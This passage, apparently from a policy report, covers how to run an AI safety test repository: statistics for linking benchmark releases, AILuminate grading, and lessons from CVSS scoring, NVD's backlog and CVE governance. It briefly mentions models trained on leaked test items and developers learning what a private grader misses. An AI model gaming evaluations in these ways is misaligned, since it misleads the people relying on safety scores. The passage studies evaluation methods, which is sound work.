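Model B looks worse than model A on the totals but better on the tests both models took. The totals are misleading because only B took the 1,000 new tests, which seem to be much harder.

Margins of error don't reveal this problem. If a model fails a share p of n independent tests, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 0.67 percentage points for A's total and 0.71 for B's. The totals differ by 4.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.9. Someone who checked only for statistical significance would confidently conclude that B is more dangerous. According to Yu and colleagues, safety benchmarks typically report no confidence intervals. They should, but an interval accounts only for chance, not for the fact that A and B were given different tests.

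On the 1,500 kept tests, the standard errors are 0.70 points for A and 0.61 for B. If the evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70² + 0.61²), or 0.93 points. B's 2-point advantage then has a 95% margin of error of 1.8 points, so it is barely statistically significant.

### Pairing the results

The paired comparison that Abbas and colleagues recommend can reduce this margin. For each test, the evaluator records a difference of 1 if only A failed, −1 if only B failed, and 0 if they got the same result. The formula is

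standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of tests)

Suppose the two models had 70 failures in common, so that A alone failed 50 tests and B alone failed 20. The test-by-test differences between their results have a standard deviation of 0.215, so the standard error is 0.56 points and the margin of error is 1.1 points. B's advantage on tests like these is probably between 0.9 and 3.1 points.

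Pairing helps here because the models tend to fail the same tests. If they had only 7 failures in common, about as many as chance would produce, the margin would still be 1.8 points. Editors must also keep each model's result on every test, because totals aren't enough to calculate a paired difference. If the tests include families of variants, the evaluator should calculate one difference for each family.

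Even this result doesn't prove that B is safer. B is the newer model, and if the release 1 tests were public, its developer may have trained it on them. The best check is to run A on the 1,000 new tests, provided that neither developer has seen them. If A fails about 35% of them, B did better on both old and new tests. If A fails 28%, as B did, B's advantage is limited to tests it could have seen in training. Contamination would then be a serious possibility, although B might instead have improved only against older kinds of attack.

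### Linking releases through anchor tests

If A is no longer available, editors can estimate how it would have done on the new tests. This requires anchor tests, which stay the same from one release to the next. It also requires a model of how safety and difficulty affect results. The simplest comes from item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

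Here s is the system's safety and d is the test's difficulty. If the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance of passing. Rearranging the formula gives

s − d = ln(chance of passing / chance of failing)

The predictions depend only on the difference between a system's safety, s, and a test's difficulty, d. Adding 5 to every s and every d would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. If editors analysed two releases separately, each would have its own zero point. Anchors fix this, because a test that hasn't changed should have the same difficulty in both releases.

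The example above has 1,500 anchors. A proper analysis would estimate a difficulty for each test, but treating all the anchors as equally difficult, and all the new tests likewise, gives a rough answer:

1. Set the anchors' difficulty at 0.
2. A passed 92% of the anchors, so its safety is ln(92/8) = 2.44. B passed 94%, so its safety is ln(94/6) = 2.75.
3. B passed 72% of the new tests, and ln(72/28) = 0.94. The new tests' difficulty is therefore 2.75 − 0.94 = 1.81.
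4. For A on the new tests, s − d is 2.44 − 1.81 = 0.63. This gives a 65% chance of passing, or about 346 failures in 1,000.

Adding A's 120 failures on the kept tests gives an estimated 466 failures out of 2,500, so A would have failed 18.6% of release 2, compared with 14.8% for B.

The estimate assumes that a single number can describe a system's safety, which is wrong for an assistant that resists planted emails but gives dangerous medical advice. It also assumes that all tests are equally good at separating safer systems from less safe ones, although more complex models can relax this assumption. The results must be independent of each other once safety and difficulty are taken into account, which is rarely true of variants of one test. Each anchor must also be as difficult for new systems as it was for old ones.

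### When anchors leak or go stale

Leaked anchors violate the last assumption. Suppose A and B are equally safe and would each fail 120 anchors, but B has trained on some of them and passes 30 that it would otherwise have failed. The figures are then the same as in the example. The calculation makes B look safer than A by 0.31 and exaggerates the difficulty of the new tests by the same amount. It predicts that A would fail 35% of the new tests, when the true figure is 28%.

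Anchors can also become less useful once nearly every system passes them. If one assistant fails 1 of the 1,500 anchors and another fails 3, the formula puts them 1.1 apart, more than three times the distance between A and B, even though the two extra failures could easily be chance. An anchor might also get easier over time if newer models recognise an outdated simulated mailbox as a test and behave more carefully than they would in a real one.

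Editors can look for leaked anchors by checking whether some have become much easier than the rest, and leave those out of the link. This won't work if all the anchors leak together, so some should be hidden tests, and developers shouldn't know which ones they are.

Errors also build up over a series of releases. If each link adds an independent margin of 1.1 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of 2.2 points. Using fewer anchors also widens the margin. With 300 instead of 1,500, the paired margin in the example would be 2.4 points, too wide to show that B's 2-point advantage was real.

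### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar model to whole benchmarks. The authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind funded the research. They wanted to compare the capabilities of models that had never taken the same benchmark. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

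Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks, much as anchor tests connect releases. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for which the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

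The method works fairly well for capabilities. Its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this "benchmark stitching" as a recent technique with "great empirical success".

Ho and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One number doesn't fully describe a model's capability, since some Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Some scores came from outside sources that tested different models in different ways. The method also uses each benchmark's average score rather than the result on each question, so splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence.

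The method can also detect a change in the pace of progress when there is only noise. In simulations where progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

A hazard repository could use this method to study long-term trends, but shouldn't use it to choose between two assistants. A more capable model usually does better at many tasks, but a model that gets better at refusing dangerous chemistry questions may not get better at ignoring planted emails. Hazard test scores are also often close to 100%, where large differences in safety barely change the score.

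### AILuminate's reference systems

MLCommons also uses shared systems to put AILuminate's scores on a scale. For each language, MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private prompts for the official test. According to the *Robust Assessment Standard*, the grader combines several AI safety models, which MLCommons has trained further for this job.

According to MLCommons, developers can practise on an offline test, which uses an open-source grader, or an online test, which uses the same private grader as the official test. Online practice should predict the official result better, but a developer who practises often enough could learn what the private grader tends to miss, even without seeing an official prompt.

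AILuminate's five grades depend mainly on a comparison with reference models, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes as among the safest accessible models with fewer than 15 billion weights and fairly open licences. According to MLCommons, a system is "Poor" if it gives more than 3 times as many violating responses as the reference system, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported when the benchmark launched that "Excellent" has a fixed minimum of 99.9% safe responses. "Good" and "Very Good" lie between "Fair" and "Excellent".

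Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 2% of prompts and an assistant does so for 4%. The assistant is graded "Fair" because its rate is twice the reference rate. If a new release has harder prompts that double both rates, the assistant is still "Fair". Grading by ratio therefore keeps grades comparable when prompts become harder, provided both rates rise by the same factor. Using open models as the reference also helps, because MLCommons can keep copies and run them on every release, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it.

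Grades remain comparable only if the reference system stays the same. If MLCommons replaced it with a safer model that gives violating responses to 1% of the original prompts, the assistant would be graded "Poor" even though it had not changed. Every published grade should therefore include the name of the reference system as well as the release.

The fixed standard for "Excellent" has no such protection against harder prompts. It also allows only 12 violating responses on 12,000 prompts, so a grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand would reach that limit through its own errors.

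On a results page for version 1.0, MLCommons warns of "considerable variance" in outcomes because of the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. Broad grades hide small differences that may be noise, but near a boundary a single response can still change the grade. If the reference rate is 2%, a system with 360 violating responses out of 12,000 is at least "Good", and one with 361 is "Fair". The page also lists hazards missing from "v0.5 of the taxonomy" as a limitation, so it is unclear which release the variance warning describes.

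### How CVSS changed its scale

CVSS, the severity scale for software vulnerabilities, has had several versions that give the same flaw different scores. Every version runs from 0 to 10, so people can easily compare scores from different versions without realizing that they mean different things.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (2015) | Recorded separately whether a user has to act. Added "scope", which is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. |
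| 3.1 (2019) | Clarified definitions but kept the formulas |
| 4.0 (2023) | Replaced scope with the effect on other systems. Split attack complexity into two questions and gave more detail on user action. |

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring systems using a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. The same 113 vulnerabilities averaged 6.37 under CVSS version 2 and 7.55 under version 3, which moves the average from "medium" to "high" in NVD's bands. A company with a rule to fix everything above 7 would have had more vulnerabilities to fix after the change, even though its software was no more dangerous.

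When CVSS version 2 arrived, NVD converted the version 1 scores of vulnerabilities published between November 2005 and November 2006 and labelled them "Version 2.0 upgrade from v1.0". For about 13,000 older vulnerabilities, it had only some of the necessary details, so it used an algorithm to fill in the rest. Without the labels, users would take these approximations for new assessments.

NVD didn't repeat this for version 3. It says in its *CVE FAQs* that it has no plans to give version 3.0 scores to vulnerabilities published before 20 December 2015, and that it plans a similar approach for version 4. It kept the existing version 2 scores and stopped producing new ones in July 2022. Vulnerabilities published in the six and a half years between those dates should therefore generally have both version 2 and version 3 scores, which lets researchers measure how the two differ.

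Some of these conversions were easier than others because the existing records contained everything needed to compute the new score. CVSS records include the answers behind each score, and version 3.1 kept the formulas of version 3.0, so the same answers give the same score. But version 3 added questions that were not in version 2, and a program can't reliably work out the missing answers from the old records. Similarly, if a test repository keeps every response, maintainers can apply a new grader to the old responses, but if they change a prompt, they have to run the systems again.

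### When scorers disagree

Even within one version of CVSS, people often score the same vulnerability differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of vulnerability under version 3.1. FAU, the university that led the study, reports in its summary, *Consistency of CVSS*, that about a third of participants chose "changed" for scope and two thirds chose "unchanged", whatever the vulnerability. For one type of attack, which requires a user to visit a compromised web page, only 58% of participants counted the visit as user action, as the official guidance does.

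When 59 participants scored the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. FAU puts the share at 35% to 55%, apparently counting each vulnerability separately. The researchers think unclear questions explain the inconsistency better than scorers' experience does. About 30% of participants had never read the official documentation.

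Professional databases disagree about scores too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared about 44,000 vulnerabilities scored by both NVD and a numbering authority. The final scores differed for 61% of them. For 73% of the numbering authorities, the typical vulnerability differed from NVD's version in at least one of the eight answers that make up a score.

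Some differences have good reasons. A supplier may know that an attack is difficult when NVD's analysts have no evidence of this. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), 228 of 320 answers (71.3%) from JetBrains, which makes programming tools, matched NVD's. In one mismatch, JetBrains rated the attack as difficult, but NVD's analyst found no obstacles that would justify that rating.

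Other differences are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues looked at groups of Microsoft vulnerabilities with the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft's own answers differed within 75 of the 159 groups. Its descriptions may be too brief to show real differences between the vulnerabilities, but an outsider can't tell whether the answers differ for that reason or by mistake.

Agreement seems to have improved since early 2025. By a broader measure, the share of numbering authorities with at least one different answer on a typical vulnerability fell from 48% to 16%. But this measure counts a vulnerability as agreed when the numbering authority was the only one to score it, so part of the improvement may come from NVD giving fewer second scores. NVD has since stopped giving them routinely.

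If a hazard repository weights tests by severity, changing the weights will change assistants' scores even when their behavior stays the same. Suppose new reviewers raise the weight of an email test from 2 to 4. Every assistant that fails it will then score worse. Reviewers should therefore set the weights before each release and keep them fixed until the next one. Several people should rate each test independently, so that editors can see how much the weights depend on who assigned them.

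### A release policy

A repository needs stable scores and a quick way to add new hazards, so it should keep two collections. The official one is released perhaps once a year, with fixed tests, graders, settings and weights. New tests go into a rolling set that can change every week. Developers can use it to find new weaknesses, and the repository should publish results from it with a date but no ranking.

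For each new release, editors should move checked tests in from the rolling set and keep enough hidden anchors for precise comparisons. They should replace some anchors each time, before the anchors leak or most systems pass them. An anchor needs to appear in at least two consecutive releases to link their scores.

The repository should then do an overlap run, in which systems that took the old release also take the new tests. Ten systems would probably be enough to show whether the new tests are harder for all systems or only some. At least a few should be open models, which the repository can store and reuse in later years. If the anchors, graders and settings haven't changed, the systems need to take only the new tests. In the earlier example, ten systems taking 1,000 new tests 20 times each would need 200,000 runs, instead of 500,000 for the whole release.

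Every published score should include the release, its comparability version and a margin of error. When systems took different releases, the repository should first compare their results on the anchors. It can also publish linked estimates like the 18.6% for A, but must label them as estimates and never mix them with measured scores in a ranking.

The release will still need corrections. The repository should decide in advance how to make them:

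| Problem | Correction |
|---|---|
| A test is broken or has leaked | Remove it from every system's score and recalculate |
| The grader is wrong | Fix it and regrade every system's stored responses |
| The wording or settings are wrong | Remove the test, and put a corrected version in the rolling set |

Each correction should raise the comparability version and appear in a numbered update, such as release 2.1. Maintainers can group minor corrections, but should publish a correction immediately if it changes which of two systems looks safer.

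Recalculating every score matters because a few bad tests can account for most of the difference between two scores. Suppose maintainers find that 30 of the 1,500 shared tests are broken. A had failed 25 of them, and B had failed 5 of those same 25. Without the broken tests, A has 95 failures in 1,470 (6.5%) and B has 85 (5.8%). B's advantage falls from 2 points to 0.7, which is less than the paired margin of 0.9. If the maintainers had announced that B was safer, they would have to withdraw that claim.

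## When submissions outrun reviewers

Checks, corrections and yearly releases take reviewers' time, and an open repository can't control how many tests people send it. NVD has had this problem with CVE records. Its analysts generally kept up until early 2024 but have since fallen so far behind that NIST no longer tries to enrich every record.

### How NVD fell behind

NVD's analysts work for a contractor, and when the contract lapsed in February 2024, enrichment almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had known since July 2022 that it would have to replace the contractor. It had to do so because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the firm. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team wasn't fully trained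 until November.

NIST had meanwhile announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. At the start of June the backlog was about 13,000 records. Because new records kept arriving, analysts would have needed to process about 6,200 a month to meet the deadline. They have never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

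NVD's backlog grew in 2025 even though NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, because about 48,000 new ones arrived. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, while the number of staff stayed at 21, according to The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions surge* (2026).

Some of the work was unnecessary. CISA started enriching CVE records in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 CISA and NIST had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. NIST didn't use CISA's data until March 2025 because NIST's system couldn't show who had supplied the data. NVD's analysts also kept calculating severity scores for vulnerabilities that already had one.

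The value of those second scores is disputed. The Office of Inspector General had three of its specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, two working separately on each. The two agreed exactly on only 8 vulnerabilities (12%). NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score, and that the law requires it to rate the severity of flaws in open-source software. The inspectors answered that the law doesn't require a separate calculation for every flaw.

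### The April 2026 rules

On 15 April 2026 NIST began to enrich only records that meet at least one of three criteria, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists:

- The flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.
- The flaw is in software that the US federal government uses.
- The flaw is in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

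NVD still lists all other records but marks them "Not Scheduled". NIST moved the whole backlog from before March 2026 into this group. It also stopped routinely adding a second severity score. It now re-analyses a changed record only if it knows the change materially affects the enrichment. Users can email NIST to ask for any of this work on a particular record.

A priority rule without a deadline may still leave urgent cases waiting. NIST's analysts were supposed to enrich flaws in CISA's catalogue first, but they had no deadline. Of 226 such flaws that the inspectors examined from February 2024 to December 2025, 34% took longer than one weekday to enrich. NIST now promises to enrich these flaws within one day.

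*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) covers the first two months of the new policy. Of 13,441 new records, 8,342 (62%) qualified for enrichment. NIST had analysed 6,759 of those, and 1,583 were still waiting. Only 2,645 records, about a fifth of the total, had a severity score from NIST. Among records NIST had finished, the median analysis time fell from more than ten days in January to less than two in June. Bos writes for a company that sells enrichment, so he has a reason to stress the gaps.

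NIST's criteria appear to be too broad for its staff to keep up with. About 4,200 records a month qualified, but even in its most productive year NIST enriched an average of only 3,500 a month. The priority queue therefore had its own backlog within two months.

### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

Submissions then grew much faster than forecast. In February 2026 FIRST predicted about 50,000 CVE records for the year, and Gamblin later predicted 70,135. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another count the next morning was 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

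Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. The AI-assisted findings come from many researchers and firms, and no single company dominates. VulnCheck credits 442 of the year's records, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software.

Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). If 62% of the August disclosures had met NIST's criteria, the priority queue alone would have received about 6,700 records. The true share may be lower, since AI tools also find flaws in obscure software that no government agency uses.

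In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, with responses due by 13 October. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* lists seven subjects for comment, including how to set priorities, how to distribute vulnerability data, and what the NVD should become. According to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026), NIST asked whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient. NIST is also building an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment.

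### Why working faster isn't enough

Suppose a test repository receives 130 submissions a week and its reviewers can handle 100. The backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 1,560 tests after a year. If reviewers take tests in order of arrival, someone who submits a test then will wait nearly 16 weeks.

Now suppose the reviewers become 45% faster and can handle 145 tests a week. The backlog shrinks by 15 a week and takes two years to clear. But if submissions double to 260 a week, as CVE records roughly did in 2026, the backlog grows by 115 a week, almost four times as fast as before the reviewers sped up.

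Submissions could easily double, because a contributor can use an AI model to write a hundred versions of the email test and submit them all in one morning. Reviewers can use AI too, but someone still has to judge whether each test measures its stated hazard.

A backlog does less harm in a test repository than at NVD. When NVD leaves a record unenriched, a hospital may be running the faulty software without knowing it. An unreviewed test doesn't expose anyone in that way, and a release needs only enough good tests to measure each hazard. If editors want 1,000 new tests a year and can review 100 a week, they can examine 5,200 candidates. They can tolerate a backlog as long as they choose well which submissions to review.

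### Poor submissions written with AI

Submissions that look finished but contain nothing useful waste a lot of reviewers' time. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes this problem at VulnCheck, whose researchers review exploit code published online. By mid-August 2026 they had looked at more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, equal to 87% of their total for 2025. Fake AI-written exploits have become common for well-publicised flaws, but the researchers most frequently rejected code repositories because they contained no exploit code, often just a stylised AI write-up or a placeholder. The equivalent for hazard tests would be three polished pages on the dangers of email assistants, with no mailbox, planted message or grader.

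The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, began paying rewards for confirmed security flaws in 2019. They ended the payments in January 2026 because of a stream of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. People can still report flaws to curl.

Rewards attract such reports because they take so little effort to produce. If a report has a one-in-fifty chance of earning $500, it is worth $10 on average to the sender, who can generate it in a minute. A maintainer may need an hour to show that it is wrong. Paying only for accepted work doesn't prevent this, since curl already did that and still received such reports. Maintainers of a test repository that offers prizes, as Humanity's Last Exam did, should expect the same behaviour and limit how many unreviewed entries each person can have.

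### Six responses compared

The table compares six responses for the repository that receives 130 tests a week. The assumptions are invented, but the comparison shows which responses reduce the work and which only change who waits.

| Response | Assumption | Weekly workload, in full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | Editors pick the 100 most useful tests | 100, with 30 tests left unscheduled |
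| More work by the submitter | A fifth of submissions disappear because the requirements are stricter | 104 |
| Automatic checks | Programs reject 40 tests | 90 |
| Trusted contributors | They send 60 tests, which take half the usual effort | 100 |
| Limits per contributor | One person sends 50 tests, and the limit is 10 | 90 |
| Breadth first | Each test gets a five-minute entry, and a full review takes two hours | About 5, plus the tests that editors choose |

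**More work by the submitter.** MITRE's authority of last resort has struggled with AI-driven demand in 2026, and MITRE plans to automatically ask for better data when someone first requests a CVE number. NVD's experience suggests that the format matters. Even large companies have had trouble writing product names to NIST's standard, so analysts have had to redo them. A form that catches mistakes immediately would avoid this. But long forms barely slow down someone who fills them in with AI, and they deter people like the nurse, who has a good test of insulin advice but may not know how to write a grader. It is better for the repository to require evidence it can rerun, as CVE's pilot for AI companies does.

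**Automatic checks** are probably the best place to start. A program can confirm that every part of a test is present, look for near-copies, and run the two scripts that show whether the test can be passed and failed. Programs are less reliable on matters of judgement. When the inspectors had an AI model score vulnerabilities for severity, they found about as much inconsistency as among their human specialists. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) promised early results from an AI workflow at NVD, including the problems in building it.

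Checking only new submissions clears an old backlog slowly. If the checks cut the weekly workload to 90 new tests, reviewers have time for only 10 old ones a week and would need three years to clear a backlog of 1,560. Editors should therefore run the same checks on the backlog. If the same share fails, 1,080 tests remain, which would still take about two years to review.

**Trusted contributors.** MITRE also plans to verify suppliers' web domains to process their requests faster. NIST now relies on trust too, usually accepting the submitter's severity score. NIST officials had warned that these scores may be biased, but the inspectors said NIST gave them no evidence of this. The danger is more obvious in a test repository, where a developer could submit 50 sound tests, earn a good reputation, and then submit tests that favor its own product. Reviewers could do fewer technical checks on a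 trusted contributor's tests, but two independent people should still decide whether each test measures its hazard.

The repository should limit how many tests each contributor can have awaiting review, not how many they can submit in a year. If the limit were ten, a contributor with ten tests in the queue could add another whenever reviewers finished one, which encourages people to send their best work first. Some people will open extra accounts to get round this. Large groups will need a higher limit, since a university team of 30 may have far more good ideas than one volunteer.

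MITRE's authority of last resort puts coverage before detail, but reconsiders this priority if the affected software turns out to be widely used. A test repository could similarly start by recording every submission's author, hazard and mechanism without judging its quality. At five minutes each, 130 entries would take about 11 hours, or as long as five full reviews. Editors would then know what was in the backlog before deciding what to review.

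The responses work best together. Programs should remove empty and broken tests, a quick entry should describe those that remain, and a priority rule should decide which ones get a full review.

### Which hazard tests to review first

NIST adds every record that meets its criteria to the priority queue, so the queue grows whenever submissions do. A test repository should rank its tests and review as many as it has time for. Three considerations seem most useful for ranking them.

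Severity is the obvious criterion for deciding which submissions to review first. A test for leaks of medical records should usually come before a test for rude replies. But severity can't be the only criterion, because contributors would soon learn to describe everything as catastrophic. Security teams have a similar problem with CVSS severity scores. Abdullahi (2026) advises them in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* to also consider evidence of exploitation, their own exposure and the effect on their business. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of vulnerabilities.

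Editors should also look for gaps in coverage. If a release has 200 tests of instructions planted in emails and three of dangerous advice in Hindi, a fourth Hindi test will probably add more than another email test.

Finally, some tests are better than others at telling assistants apart. Ten assistants form 45 pairs. If five assistants fail a test, the test separates 25 of those pairs. If one fails, it separates 9, and if none fails, it separates none. Editors can estimate this with a cheap trial run, but they shouldn't give the estimate much weight, because a test with a faulty grader can separate assistants too.

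With 100 reviews a week, editors might spend 40 on the most severe hazards, 30 on gaps and 10 on tests that distinguish well between assistants. They could choose the other 20 at random from the whole backlog, which would give unusual tests a chance of being reviewed and let editors estimate how many tests in the backlog are unsound. After 13 weeks, reviewers would have examined 260 random tests. If 78 were unsound, editors could estimate that about 30% of the backlog is unsound, give or take 6 percentage points.

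Tests based on attacks that are harming people now should skip the ranking and have a deadline, as flaws in CISA's catalogue do. One working day is long enough to run the automatic checks and alert a reviewer, but probably not to complete a full review.

### How a backlog biases scores

Reviewers under pressure tend to check the quick tests first. Suppose 100 of the 130 weekly submissions are simple chat prompts, and the other 30 are tests like the email one, which need a simulated environment and take much longer to check. If reviewers judge themselves by the number of tests they finish, they will review the 100 prompts and leave the rest.

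An assistant that fails 4% of the 100 prompts and 20% of the 30 other tests would fail 10 of all 130, or 7.7%. Its failure rate on the reviewed tests alone would be 4%. Even if every reviewed test is sound, that score leaves out the hazards that arise when an assistant can use tools.

Deliberate priorities also bias a collection. NVD's newly enriched records now mostly concern software that the US government uses or considers critical, so a trend among them may not hold for the software that a small business uses. If a test repository favours severe hazards, they will make up a larger share of its release than of the submissions. That priority is reasonable, but the overall score will then depend on the editors' selection.

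For each hazard, the repository should publish the number of tests submitted, reviewed and still awaiting review. A hospital could then see, for example, that the medical score is based on 40 tests and that another 260 are unreviewed. The editors could also give each hazard a fixed weight in the overall score, so that a review backlog for one hazard doesn't reduce that hazard's influence.

### Showing what nobody has reviewed

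*The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) records the totals on NVD's public dashboard after NIST changed its policy. The dashboard showed 123,755 records as "Not Scheduled" on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May. Jericho couldn't tell what had happened to the other 76,967, or whether NIST intended to enrich them.

There is probably an innocent explanation, since NIST had announced that it would move a large group of records to a different status, "Modified After Enrichment", in batches. But a reader who saw only the dashboard could have thought NIST had enriched tens of thousands of records in three weeks. Users already had reason to distrust the dashboard, because two of its figures had been wrong from at least March to July 2025. When the inspectors surveyed people who had signed an open letter about NVD's problems, 75% of respondents said they relied on NVD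 less than before the backlog.

Each hazard test should have one of a few plain statuses, such as "waiting for review", "not scheduled", "in review", "admitted" or "rejected", with the date and reason for the latest change. The status should never be blank, since some users will take a blank to mean that reviewers found no problems. If editors move many tests at once, they should publish how many moved between each pair of statuses.

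Like a "disputed" label, the status should appear in downloaded files and in the output of any software that runs the tests. The standard download should leave out unreviewed tests, so that people have to choose to include them. Evaluators who include them should report those results separately. If an assistant fails 5 of 100 admitted tests and 30 of 100 unreviewed ones, the combined figure of 17.5% is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 30 failures came from broken tests.

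Maintainers should also tell contributors when a test is unlikely to be reviewed this year. Contributors may then be able to improve the test, find a specialist to vouch for it, or publish it elsewhere. NIST missed its September 2024 target for clearing the backlog and still hadn't announced a new one by the end of 2025. Maintainers would do better to publish the current waiting time every week, even when it is embarrassingly long.

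## Who pays for the repository and who controls it

A long queue slows a repository down, but running out of money may leave it without the staff and website it needs to number new entries. CVE came close to this in April 2025, and people still disagree about who should pay for it and run it.

### How CVE nearly lost its contract

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE might not be renewed by the US government. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that the money paid for the programme's website and about a dozen analysts. The contract also covered related work such as CWE.

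Old records would have survived because other databases hold copies. New ones were in more danger because hundreds of numbering authorities write their own records but rely on a central service to reserve and publish the numbers. Without it, they could have kept describing flaws in their own advisories, but nobody could have ensured that each flaw had one number.

The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute, which secured funding until March 2026 (*CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*, Infosecurity Magazine). The programme kept running after that date. Tod Beardsley, the Board member who counted disputed records, wrote for runZero in July 2026 that CISA pays for CVE one year at a time. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said in September that the agency would sustain CVE "into the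 foreseeable future". His statement is encouraging, but it doesn't bind Congress or CISA's next leaders.

Outsiders can't easily judge how secure CVE's funding is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* objects that the program's annual budget isn't public. CVE's own Board members asked for the exact terms of MITRE's $57.8 million contract and had received no answer by September 2025.

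### Who holds which power

CISA pays for CVE, MITRE does the daily work as Secretariat, and the Board approves the rules. Any participant can propose a rule change to the Secretariat, which must present it to the Board. Under the CVE Program's rules, the Board must consider how the change would affect participants, give advance notice, let them comment, and document its decision. No change may apply to numbers already assigned or records already published.

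The rules set no minimum notice period. The Board approved the current version on 20 August 2026, and it took effect five days later. Participants may have seen drafts well before that, but a supplier that had to rewrite its reporting terms would have had little time after the final decision.

The Board has much less control over the work itself. Beardsley says he is "desperate for some actual board authority" to make MITRE update the website and demand better data. CISA has only 3 of the 24 seats, but in his view it has outsized influence because it pays for everything. One of the three, Lindsey Cerkovnik, planned to leave the agency for a new job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

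MITRE's roles also overlap. If someone objected to a record that MITRE wrote as the authority of last resort, MITRE would presumably also hear the appeal, as a top-level Root.

CVE publishes its Board's minutes, so outsiders can see who takes part. The minutes for 19 August 2026 show that at least 8 of the 24 Board members worked for companies that make software or hardware, including Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. Only 14 people attended, and 6 of them (43%) came from those companies, compared with at least a third of the full Board. The list doesn't include every interest a member has. For example, it gives Beardsley's affiliation as Austin Hackers Anonymous, a group he helped to found, although he works for runZero.

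### Government, foundation or global catalogue

CISA argued in September 2025 that it should lead CVE because it is accountable to the American people. It said private bodies have conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. This is a good argument against letting software companies run CVE, but a weaker one against a charity, which has no shareholders.

Several Board members, speaking anonymously to The Record, denied that CISA had ever been the programme's steward. They said volunteers around the world supply about 90% of its material. Over six months in 2025, US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 of nearly 23,500 new records, or 9.6%. These figures show that CVE depends on its contributors, but they exclude the cost of the central service they all use.

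US law allows CISA to run CVE but doesn't specifically require it to. Moira Bergin, who leads cyber policy for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said this makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency to account (Nextgov/FCW, *EU wants to support bedrock cyber vulnerability program, top official says*, 2026). *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to change the law through the annual defence bill.

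The amendment would put CVE under CISA's legal control and limit the Board to 15 members. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, initially including at least five from the existing Board, and could remove members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. CISA could keep unspent CVE money past the end of a financial year, although Congress would still have to provide the money. On 29 June the House Rules Committee cleared the amendment for debate, according to runZero. The next day the full House rejected the terms for debating the defence bill, so members did not debate or vote on the amendment. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, that officials have also warned that rigid rules could make it harder for CVE to adapt.

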